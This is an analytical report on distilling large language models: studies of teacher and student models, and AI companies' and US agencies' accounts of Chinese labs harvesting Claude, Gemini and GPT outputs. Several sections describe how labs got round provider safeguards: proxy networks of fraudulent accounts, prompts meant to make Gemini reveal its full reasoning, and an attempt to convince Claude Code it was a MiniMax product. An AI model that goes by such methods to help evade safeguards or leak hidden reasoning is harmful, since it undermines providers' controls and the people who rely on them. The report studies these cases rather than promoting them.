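Software work is a harder test than contest mathematics because a model has to read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The usual benchmark has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) raised the same base model's score to 40.2% with about ten times as many runs, all by the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they also changed the software the model works through.

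A lab with enough chips can also get a model to that level without a teacher. *DeepSWE* (Luo, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used only reinforcement learning, on about 4,500 programming tasks, to raise Qwen3-32B from 23% to 42.2%. The run took six days on 64 chips, or about 9,200 chip-hours. Qwen3-32B was a newer and better starting point, so the scores don't show which route takes less compute.

The highest published scores for students on this benchmark come from an experiment that Anthropic described in October 2026 in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student that learned from the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, compared with 71.8% with summarised traces.

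The difference of 8.6 points is 43 problems out of 500, and it means the full traces cut the student's failures by about 30%. With 500 problems, chance in which ones a model solves would give a standard error of about 2.7 points on such a difference, so that kind of chance is unlikely to explain the result. Scores can also vary between training runs, and a single pair of scores isn't enough to estimate how much.

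The difference between those two scores shows how much more the student gained from full traces than from summaries. The total benefit of having Opus as a teacher also depends on what the student scored beforehand. If it started at 70%, the summaries added under two points and nearly all the benefit came from the full traces. If it started at 40%, the summaries alone added more than thirty points. 许 does not give that starting score, and the article's text omits the student's name and the number of traces. The experiment is good evidence that the detail in a trace matters, but these two numbers are not enough to work out how much of a rival's score came from Claude.

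OpenAI made a similar comparison in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), which argues for protecting exact reasoning traces on safety grounds. According to the summary in O'Shei (2026), *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Students that saw the exact traces did better than those that saw high-level summaries, and were still ahead after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

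Both companies were defending a decision to hide traces that customers pay for, so they had an interest in finding that the traces are valuable. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), however, in which a university group tested such defences, found that data easily obtained from current APIs could improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces, once the student had also gone through reinforcement learning.

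The amount of reinforcement learning may explain the disagreement. OpenAI's students received only a little, and more of it could help a student that starts slightly behind catch up. How outsiders use the summaries probably matters too. Javaheri and colleagues warn about anything that lets an attacker reconstruct an approximate trace, and a reconstructed trace is better teaching material than the summary it came from. That would fit the finding that wrong answers in a trace do little harm as long as the steps are coherent. No one has directly tested either explanation on long programming tasks, where an approximate trace might be a poorer substitute for the original.

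### Narrow gains

A student can improve a lot at what its teacher demonstrated and get worse at other things. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, one on a larger Qwen model's solutions and another with reinforcement learning. Both got better at mathematics, but the copy that imitated solutions often lost general ability, while the reinforcement-learning copy also improved on other kinds of task.

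This is probably because imitation trains the student to produce text it would not have written itself, which changes parameters that its other abilities also depend on. Reinforcement learning selects among the student's own attempts, so it changes the model less. A lab can reduce the damage by mixing many subjects into the training data, as DeepSeek did when it included about 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions and other general tasks.

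Another weakness is that many of these experiments use Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model by reinforcement learning with random rewards, given regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Models from other families did not show this effect. Qwen models evidently already have mathematical skills that almost any further training can bring out, so a study that credits all of a Qwen student's improvement to its teacher probably overstates the teacher's contribution.

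A developer can check for this by training the student on its own correct answers. The student attempts each problem several times, and the developer fine-tunes it on the attempts that were right. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed in *STaR* that this can work well even with a weak model. Their 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which was about 30 times larger.

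In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used self-distillation as a control. They work at CTGT, a company with its own finance models to promote. A student that learned from DeepSeek V4 Flash became better at financial reasoning, but a copy of the student that learned from its own output reached the same score. The student was already capable and the subject was narrow, so the finding may not carry over to harder work, where a model would produce few correct solutions of its own to learn from.

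The same study found that a student doesn't necessarily take on its teacher's other habits. V4 Flash censored far more on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions, a gap of 45 points on the study's scale. Students trained on its financial reasoning stayed at the censorship level of the American model they started from. Students of ChatGPT in 2023 had copied its style because the training text was full of it, whereas financial problems gave V4 Flash few occasions to censor.

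### Reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning, in which a student model must learn from its own attempts, not another model's. Lambert argues in Interconnects that this has made distillation from a stronger model harder.

The reason is in how the training works. Let y be an attempt, π(y) the probability that the student gives it, r its reward and b the average reward on that problem. The basic method changes the student's parameters in the direction

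average over the student's attempts of (r − b) × ∇ log π(y)

where ∇ log π(y) is the change that would make y more likely. Attempts that did better than average become more probable and the others less so. The average is only correct if the attempts come from the student. To use a teacher's attempts instead, a developer would have to weight each one by π(y) / μ(y), where μ(y) is the probability that the teacher gives it.

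That weight is useless for a long trace. It is a product over all the tokens, so small differences multiply and nearly every attempt would get a weight close to zero. If the student's probability is typically 90% of the teacher's at each token, the weight for a 10,000-token trace is 0.9 to the power 10,000, or about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸. Even at 99.9%, it is about 0.00004.

Researchers have avoided this problem by giving up the exact correction. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) mixed R1's traces with the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning and adjusted the weighting so that unlikely but useful tokens still counted. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the student scored on average over six points higher than with comparable methods that used only its own attempts. Another model's text can therefore contribute to reinforcement learning,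 but the student in this experiment still had to generate most of its attempts itself.

A teacher's larger contribution comes before the reinforcement learning starts. A model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, since none is better than average. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries and makes 16 attempts at each problem. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, so the student wastes nearly all its computation. If a few thousand worked examples from the teacher raise its success rate to one in ten, the chance becomes 81%. The student still generates every attempt, but it learns from about fifty times as many problems.

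*DeepScaleR* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines distillation with reinforcement learning. Its starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1, scored 28.8% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning on about 40,000 problems raised the score to 43.1% and took 3,800 hours of chip time. That is little compute for a reasoning model, partly because the student had already been trained on R1's outputs.

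A strong base model can do without such help. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and no worked examples, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1-Zero had the same 671-billion-parameter base as R1, but its writing was hard to read and sometimes switched languages. A lab can also pay human experts for starting examples, or use self-distillation. If a teacher disappeared, a well-equipped lab would lose some time and money at the start of training but could still use reinforcement learning, which produces most of the later gains.

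### Teachers as graders and task writers

The argument about attempts doesn't cover problems and grades, which a lab can also get from a stronger model. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* describes how a lab can use such a model to clean and score its existing datasets, and to rank responses, which gives the lab preference data without paying human raters.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student model on conversations written by an OpenAI model. They then trained it on GPT-4's ratings of answers that a range of other models had given to about 64,000 prompts. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes higher-rated answers more likely and doesn't require the student to generate any text during training. The whole process took a few hours. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the student scored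 7.34 out of 10, while a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta scored 6.86. However, GPT-4 also grades MT-Bench, so the student may have learned GPT-4's preferences.

Grading can also supply a large share of the computation, and may take more operations than the student's own work. If a student with 32 billion parameters writes a 10,000-token attempt and then learns from it, it uses about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token for writing and six for learning. A teacher with an assumed 300 billion active parameters would use 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP just to read the attempt before marking it. The gap in chip time would be smaller or might reverse, because chips run models much more efficiently when the models are reading text than when they are writing it.

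In reinforcement learning, the student's attempts have to run on the lab's own compute, but the grading doesn't. In the comparison by Hong and colleagues, grades based on the teacher's criteria helped the student far more than copying the teacher's solutions did. A capable student may therefore gain more from a stronger model's grading than from its demonstrations.

Using a rival's model this way in a live training run is difficult in practice. A run that makes 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step needs 8,192 marks per step, promptly and without interruption. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude for marking in a campaign of about 150,000 exchanges, which would last about 18 steps at one mark per exchange. Lambert considers it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude in a live run, because its access was spread over so many accounts. A lab could more easily collect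 a limited number of marks, train its own grader on them and use that grader from then on.

In mathematics and much of programming, which don't need such a grader, the teacher is more useful for creating tasks. A task can stay useful as long as the student sometimes fails it. Developers still have to check that the tasks are solvable and that a model can't get the reward by a trick. A stronger model can help with these checks, but the student's lab has to build the software in which an agent tries thousands of tasks at once.

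### Students that surpass their teachers

Students trained only to imitate their teachers have outperformed them in several controlled experiments, including one on chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on games by players rated up to 1,000, who are roughly beginners. When the model always chose its most probable move, it played at a rating of about 1,500.

A model can outplay the beginners it learned from because they make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of the players find the best move and the other 60% are spread evenly across ten bad ones. A model that learns the players' habits exactly gives the best move a probability of 40% and each bad one 6%. If it then always picks the most probable move, it plays the best one every time, which no single player does. This works only if the players' errors differ. A model trained on games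 by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to too little variety in those games.

A student can also have capabilities that its teacher lacks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, the student did much better than its teacher and came close to the level of GPT-3.5. It seems to have learned from the labels which task to do, and done it using capabilities it already had. It still did worse than GPT-4 fine-tuned on correct labels, so the weak teacher also limited its performance.

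Weaker teachers also use less compute to generate each solution. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared solutions from Google's 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The smaller model could generate three times as many solutions with the same compute. Its solutions contained more faulty reasoning, but they covered more problems and solved them in more ways, and students trained on them did better. Even the 27-billion-parameter model learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own.

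These results involve weak teachers, but a lab behind the frontier needs to know whether it can overtake a strong one. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters trained largely on synthetic text, much of it written by GPT-4o. Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o on GPQA (56.1% to 50.6%) and on a set of mathematics problems (80.4% to 74.6%). On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, it scored 3.0%, compared with 39.4% for GPT-4o.

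Phi-4 learned from more than its teacher's output. Microsoft also trained it on selected web pages and books, and checked many of the synthetic solutions by running code or comparing several answers. Filtering like this can make the training set better than the teacher's average output. Reinforcement learning can also reward correct solutions the teacher would never have found, because it scores them against an answer key. When nobody can check answers independently, training has no comparable way to separate the teacher's mistakes from its insights.

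A lab can also learn from several teachers and take the best of each. But it can't easily make up the delay, because the owner of a strong model may already be training the next one when outsiders first get to use it. In Interconnects, Lambert thinks Chinese labs are unlikely to pass the American frontier through distillation, but he rejects the claim that distillation makes this impossible, and says that much depends on when each lab releases its models.

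## What AI companies found in their usage logs

Some of the evidence on whether a particular lab trained its products on a rival's model comes from the records of companies that sell access to their models. Experiments can't show this, only that a student model gains from a stronger model's text. A provider can record API requests and responses, along with the account, payment method and network address behind them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each used such records to allege distillation that breaks their terms of service or access rules. They published their conclusions and some totals but not the underlying logs, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

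### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It opened an investigation with its partner Microsoft into whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to OODA Loop's summary of Bloomberg reporting. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives committee on China, in which it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' capabilities and of using new methods to evade OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026).

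The memo's most specific claims are about access. In a Reuters report carried by The News, OpenAI says it saw users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees develop ways around its restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also says DeepSeek employees wrote code to automatically collect outputs from American models for distillation. Neither claim gives a number of exchanges, so both are consistent with either a large training set or a small trial.

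On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a rise in attempts to copy Gemini's abilities. In one campaign, the senders used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make the model reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google inferred from the variety of the prompts that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

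A hundred thousand prompts is a small number compared with the counts Anthropic later published, but a student model may need far fewer. The s1 model learned from 1,000 Gemini traces. The number of prompts therefore matters less than whether the senders obtained full traces. Google says it "lowered the risk" from the campaign but doesn't say whether the senders obtained any traces.

Google did not name any lab or country in its report, although Uren (2026) writes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all blamed Chinese companies that February. Google attributed the attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and said it had seen no direct attacks on leading models in 2025 from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

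### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has published the most detail. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese labs. The usage figures all count exchanges, each of which is one request to the model and its reply.

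| Lab | Disclosed in 2026 | Period counted | Exchanges | What the lab sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
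| Alibaba | June | 22 April – 5 June | Over 28.8 million | |
| Alibaba | September | May – July | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | September | May – July | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grading, tasks, cybersecurity skills |
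| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Better versions of its own users' sessions |
| SenseTime | September | Not given | No count | Transcripts bought from data vendors |
| MiniMax | September | Not given | No count | Exchanges through its own proxy service |

The June figures come from Reuters' description of the letter, in a report carried by Euronext. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Alibaba campaign was larger than the three February campaigns combined.

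Adding the two Alibaba figures together could count some exchanges twice, because both periods include 1 May to 5 June. If "May to July" means three full months and the June count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the 56 days after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the earlier period. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to it. The first explanation is possible, since Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

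The change in DeepSeek's figures is also hard to interpret. In February DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges Anthropic disclosed, while MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths. By September DeepSeek's count was 80 times higher, even though it covered only two weeks of traffic. But Anthropic did not say what period the February count covers, and by July DeepSeek was collecting exchanges differently, by passing its own customers' requests to Claude.

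### How the exchanges became training data

Anthropic describes the process most fully for Alibaba. Operators affiliated with the company gave Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 programming problems and other long tasks, and got the models to write out their reasoning along with their answers. They then converted the transcripts into examples for supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic says these examples helped train Alibaba's Qwen models, distilling Claude's capabilities into versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. DeepSeek had earlier used a similar method to fine-tune a Qwen model, but with solutions from its own model, R1.

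This is far more material than any of the published experiments used. When a model works as an agent, each step, such as reading a file or running a test, is usually a separate exchange. If a task takes 50 exchanges, 151 million exchanges would cover about 3 million tasks. The SWE-smith experiment used roughly 5,000 runs by Claude.

Generating the replies may also have taken a lot of computation. At Lambert's assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. A teacher with 10¹¹ active parameters would need about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to generate the smaller amount, and one with 10¹² would need about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate the larger. The higher figure is nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute DeepSeek used to train R1. Anthropic's chips would have done this computation over three months to answer Alibaba's requests, so none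 of it would count as Alibaba's own compute.

The true figure could be much lower. A single step in a programming task may produce only a few hundred tokens, and Alibaba may have thrown away most of what it collected. Even 1.5 trillion tokens would be 75 times the size of the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, so it seems unlikely that every exchange was that long and was used for training.

Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude as a programmer and researcher, to help develop its internal software for building models, its reinforcement-learning environments and its research on model architecture. This is another way for one lab's compute to speed up another's progress, though it counts as distillation only if Claude's replies went into a training set. A lab that builds a better training environment with Claude's help benefits from it even if it never trains on Claude's output.

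Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. While the campaign was still running, Anthropic released a new Claude model. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

A lab that can switch teacher models in a day can start collecting data from a better model almost as soon as it is released. Most of the remaining delay comes from gathering enough text, training on it and testing the result. A quick switch doesn't prove that the traffic was for distillation, since many ordinary customers also move to a new model on its first day.

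In September Anthropic added that MiniMax had used a shell company with no obvious link to itself to run a proxy service, which resells access to a model and hides who is using it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect customers' exchanges with those models for training. That is a reasonable inference, but a company could also resell access just for the revenue, and Anthropic doesn't report tracing exchanges from this service into a MiniMax model.

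Two other labs allegedly collected exchanges through their existing customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, saved at least some of the exchanges, and extracted reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek selected requests from people who were using coding tools such as Claude Code. Some of the forwarded material was confidential, including live passwords and company documents, and the customers probably didn't know where it was going.

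A lab that relays its customers' requests to a strong model gets realistic tasks and that model's answers to them, while another company's chips serve the customers. Relaying could also distort measurements of the lab's capability, because someone who tests its model through its online service might receive some of Claude's answers. Anthropic doesn't suggest that this affected any published score, and evaluators can avoid the problem by running the model themselves if the lab lets them download it.

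Xiaomi used its own MiMo models to answer its customers, then replayed the saved conversations through Claude to create data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Claude also reconstructed the software environments the developers had been working in and judged the quality of answers. Most of this traffic began just as a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending. Anthropic thinks Xiaomi may have offered the trial to attract developers whose sessions it could use.

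Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu and says most of them cleaned up reasoning that Zhipu had already extracted from Claude. Anthropic's more exact count for the cleaning process is 770,609, about a quarter of that total, and it doesn't explain the difference. Zhipu also had Claude grade outputs, filter training data and write tasks with solutions and tests. Because much of this traffic processed material Zhipu already had, three million exchanges could yield far fewer than three million training examples, so the totals are a poor basis for ranking the labs by how much they learned.

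### How Anthropic identified the labs

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so these labs couldn't sign up directly. They used proxy services that spread requests over thousands of accounts, many opened with false identities or stolen payment details. The traffic on each account could then look modest. In the campaign described in the June letter, almost 25,000 accounts produced 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, an average of about 26 per account per day, which a single developer could easily send.

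Anthropic therefore looked for connections between accounts. In February, it said that the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, and that it had used request metadata (technical details sent with each request) to trace accounts to specific researchers at the lab. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic said it was highly confident in each attribution.

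AI companies also have to work out the purpose of the traffic. Anthropic's main sign of distillation is a huge number of similar requests about one narrow skill that is useful for training. But businesses that use Claude for a single job also send repetitive requests, as do labs that benchmark Claude against their own models. The content of some requests is stronger evidence. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete, which a benchmark comparison wouldn't require. It also asked for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

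The September disclosure also describes what labs did with the replies after receiving them. Anthropic gives no general explanation of how it knows this, but one likely source is the labs' own use of Claude for programming. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs, so the instructions and code for that work would have passed through Anthropic's systems. Such records would be strong evidence of how a lab designed its training process, but weaker evidence of what went into the model it released, since labs run many experiments whose results they don't use.

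Proxy services also make it difficult to tell who sent which requests. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Uren describes a grey market whose customers include professors, students, developers and hobbyists, who pay as much as 70–90% below official prices. Anthropic's count for one lab depends on how well it separates that lab's traffic from other traffic on the same network, and Anthropic publishes no margin of error.

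OpenAI and Anthropic each concluded that DeepSeek had hidden access to their models, which makes the case stronger than it would be from one provider alone. Their agreement doesn't help much in estimating the amount of access, because OpenAI's quoted statements give no figure to compare with Anthropic's.

### Use, benefit and traffic elsewhere

A provider can count the replies it sent but normally can't see which ones a lab kept. The count can be too high because developers often discard most of what they collect, as the s1 team did. It can also be too low because a lab may train on other people's exchanges with the model. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. In Anthropic's records, such an exchange would appear to come from whoever originally sent it. According to Uren, selling these logs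 to Chinese model makers helps proxy services charge so little.

Each company's logs also cover only its own service. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking challenges. It first tried to get solutions from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but Anthropic says its safeguards made this unproductive. Zhipu switched to the top model of another American lab and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic could therefore see the grading, while the other lab would have had the record of the solutions being produced. When a lab's traffic at one provider falls, the lab may just have switched to another provider's model. It could also have moved to an open model, which it can run on its own chips, where no outside company sees the exchanges.

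The benefit is even harder to establish, because only the student's lab could train a comparison copy without Claude's outputs. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so the campaigns plausibly helped. But a capable student can sometimes gain as much from its own output, as in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

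Even so, Anthropic said in its February post that the rapid advances of Chinese labs "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Usage logs can't support a claim about how much of a lab's progress came from distillation, which would require comparisons between labs. The June letter claimed that the Alibaba campaign would help China reach the level of Mythos Preview sooner. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that isn't available to the general public, and Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil it. The Alibaba campaign used Opus as its teacher, so any progress beyond Opus would have to come largely from Alibaba's own work and compute.

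### The companies' interests and the replies

These companies compete with the labs they accuse, and they released some of their findings at times that suited them. OpenAI told the House committee that it was sending its update before DeepSeek's expected release of a new model at Lunar New Year, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI alleges DeepSeek copied its AI models, raises concerns with US lawmakers*. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent its June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren before a hearing on AI. In the letter, Anthropic urged the government to penalise Chinese labs for bad behaviour and pointed out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment in which the company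 is both victim and hero.

Anthropic also has a policy to defend. It has long supported US export controls on advanced chips, and the success of Chinese labs might suggest that those controls don't work. In February it argued that distillation explains much of that success, and that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. The second claim is weak for collecting data, because the rival's chips generate the replies. Fine-tuning on those replies can also take little compute, as the estimate for R1 showed. The claim is stronger for the reinforcement learning that usually follows, which runs mostly on the lab's own chips.

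Anthropic also has money at stake in its dispute with Alibaba, which Fortune (2026) connected to Anthropic's stock market listing and the question of whether a leading lab can defend its advantage. A company that blames fraud for its rivals' progress can argue that enforcement would protect its lead, but it also has to admit to investors that others have found a way to copy part of its product.

Critics have also pointed to Anthropic's own conduct. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. This history weakens Anthropic's moral position but doesn't affect whether it counted the exchanges correctly.

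The accused companies gave few direct answers when the first disclosures came out. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded to Anthropic's February post when TechInformed covered it. In June, Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters and had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times before it published its article. Anthropic's September account includes no comment from the seven labs it names.

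The Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute. He called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Distillation is common, but his argument doesn't address Anthropic's complaint, which is about false accounts and the lack of permission. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself less than three months later.

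Moonshot has given the clearest denial, though it was responding to the US government. In July the White House alleged that the company had used Fable to create its Kimi K3 model (Semafor, *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's September account, by contrast, describes Moonshot traffic that went mostly to Opus. According to DW (2026), Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's performance came from original improvements to the model's underlying architecture, not from distillation. This denial concerns the source of K3's performance, so it could be true even if Moonshot had also collected Claude's reasoning and trained on it.

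## Government findings, published records and China's reply

The White House had been warning about distillation for months before it accused Moonshot. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The government's most detailed account is joint advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published on 8 September.

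### The joint advisory

The three agencies allege that since at least late 2024, six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of exchanges. The table lists the main allegations. The entry for Z.AI, another name for Zhipu, is based on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Company | Period | American models named | What the company sought | Its own model |
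|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 – mid-2025 | Twelve, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agents | V3, R1 |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | Eighteen names, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Reinforcement learning, software engineering, mathematics | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation | Qwen |
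| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, three Gemini models | Reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, software engineering | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 – early 2026 | Four Claude models, five GPT-5 models | Coding, agents | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning traces | |

The agencies describe the methods in some detail. Chinese companies sent requests through proxy services and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread the load across them. MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies list models and skills for each company but don't show the supporting records.

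Some of the material repeats what Anthropic published in February, including MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model and the method DeepSeek used to draw out Claude's reasoning. SecureWorld notes that the agencies also point to industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The government and Anthropic may therefore be relying on the same logs where they agree. But the agencies must have had other sources, perhaps other companies' logs or their own intelligence. They accuse StepFun, which Anthropic's disclosures don't name, and list models from Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI).

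Several of the details don't fit the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled the twelve American models to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At most three of the twelve were available by then: GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini", if that means GPT-4o mini. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, and Google's previews of Gemini 2.5 followed that spring. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so these three also don't fit the "mid-2025" end date the agencies give.

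The agencies may be using "V3" and "R1" to mean whole series of models. DeepSeek released a new version of V3 in March 2025 and of R1 in May, then V3.1 and V3.2 later that year. Claude 3.7 or Gemini 2.5 could have contributed to some of these, but not to the original V3 and R1, which made DeepSeek famous and are the source of the cost figure that the agencies dispute.

The lists of alleged teachers contain other oddities. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro, one of its alleged teachers, came out in November, so it could only have helped with later versions. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download under a licence that doesn't forbid training other models on its outputs. The same list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which is Google's nickname for that model.

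One possible explanation is that the agencies took some model names from the settings of software that routes requests among many models, since they describe the companies using such software. This is a guess, but if it is right, those names show that a lab could call the models, not that it trained on their replies.

The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' model development, not a supplement to it. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the scale of a campaign doesn't show how much it improved a model. A thousand traces improved the s1 model far more than millions of tokens of chat improved ChatGPT's imitators. The companies also train their own base models, which takes most of the compute used for a model like V3. To show that distillation is the core, the agencies would need to estimate how much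 worse the Chinese models would be without it.

A narrower version of the claim could still be true. A lab might build its own base model but depend on a rival's model for nearly all its training examples of, say, long programming tasks. Losing access to that model would then badly hurt that skill without affecting others.

The agencies are more careful about the Chinese state, which they say was "likely" aware of the campaigns. US intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" to mean a probability of 55% to 80%, though the advisory may be using it more loosely. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that saying the state knew of the campaigns is a weaker claim than saying it directed them. SecureWorld considers even the state's knowledge an inference and finds no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed the campaigns.

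### What the $5.6 million covered

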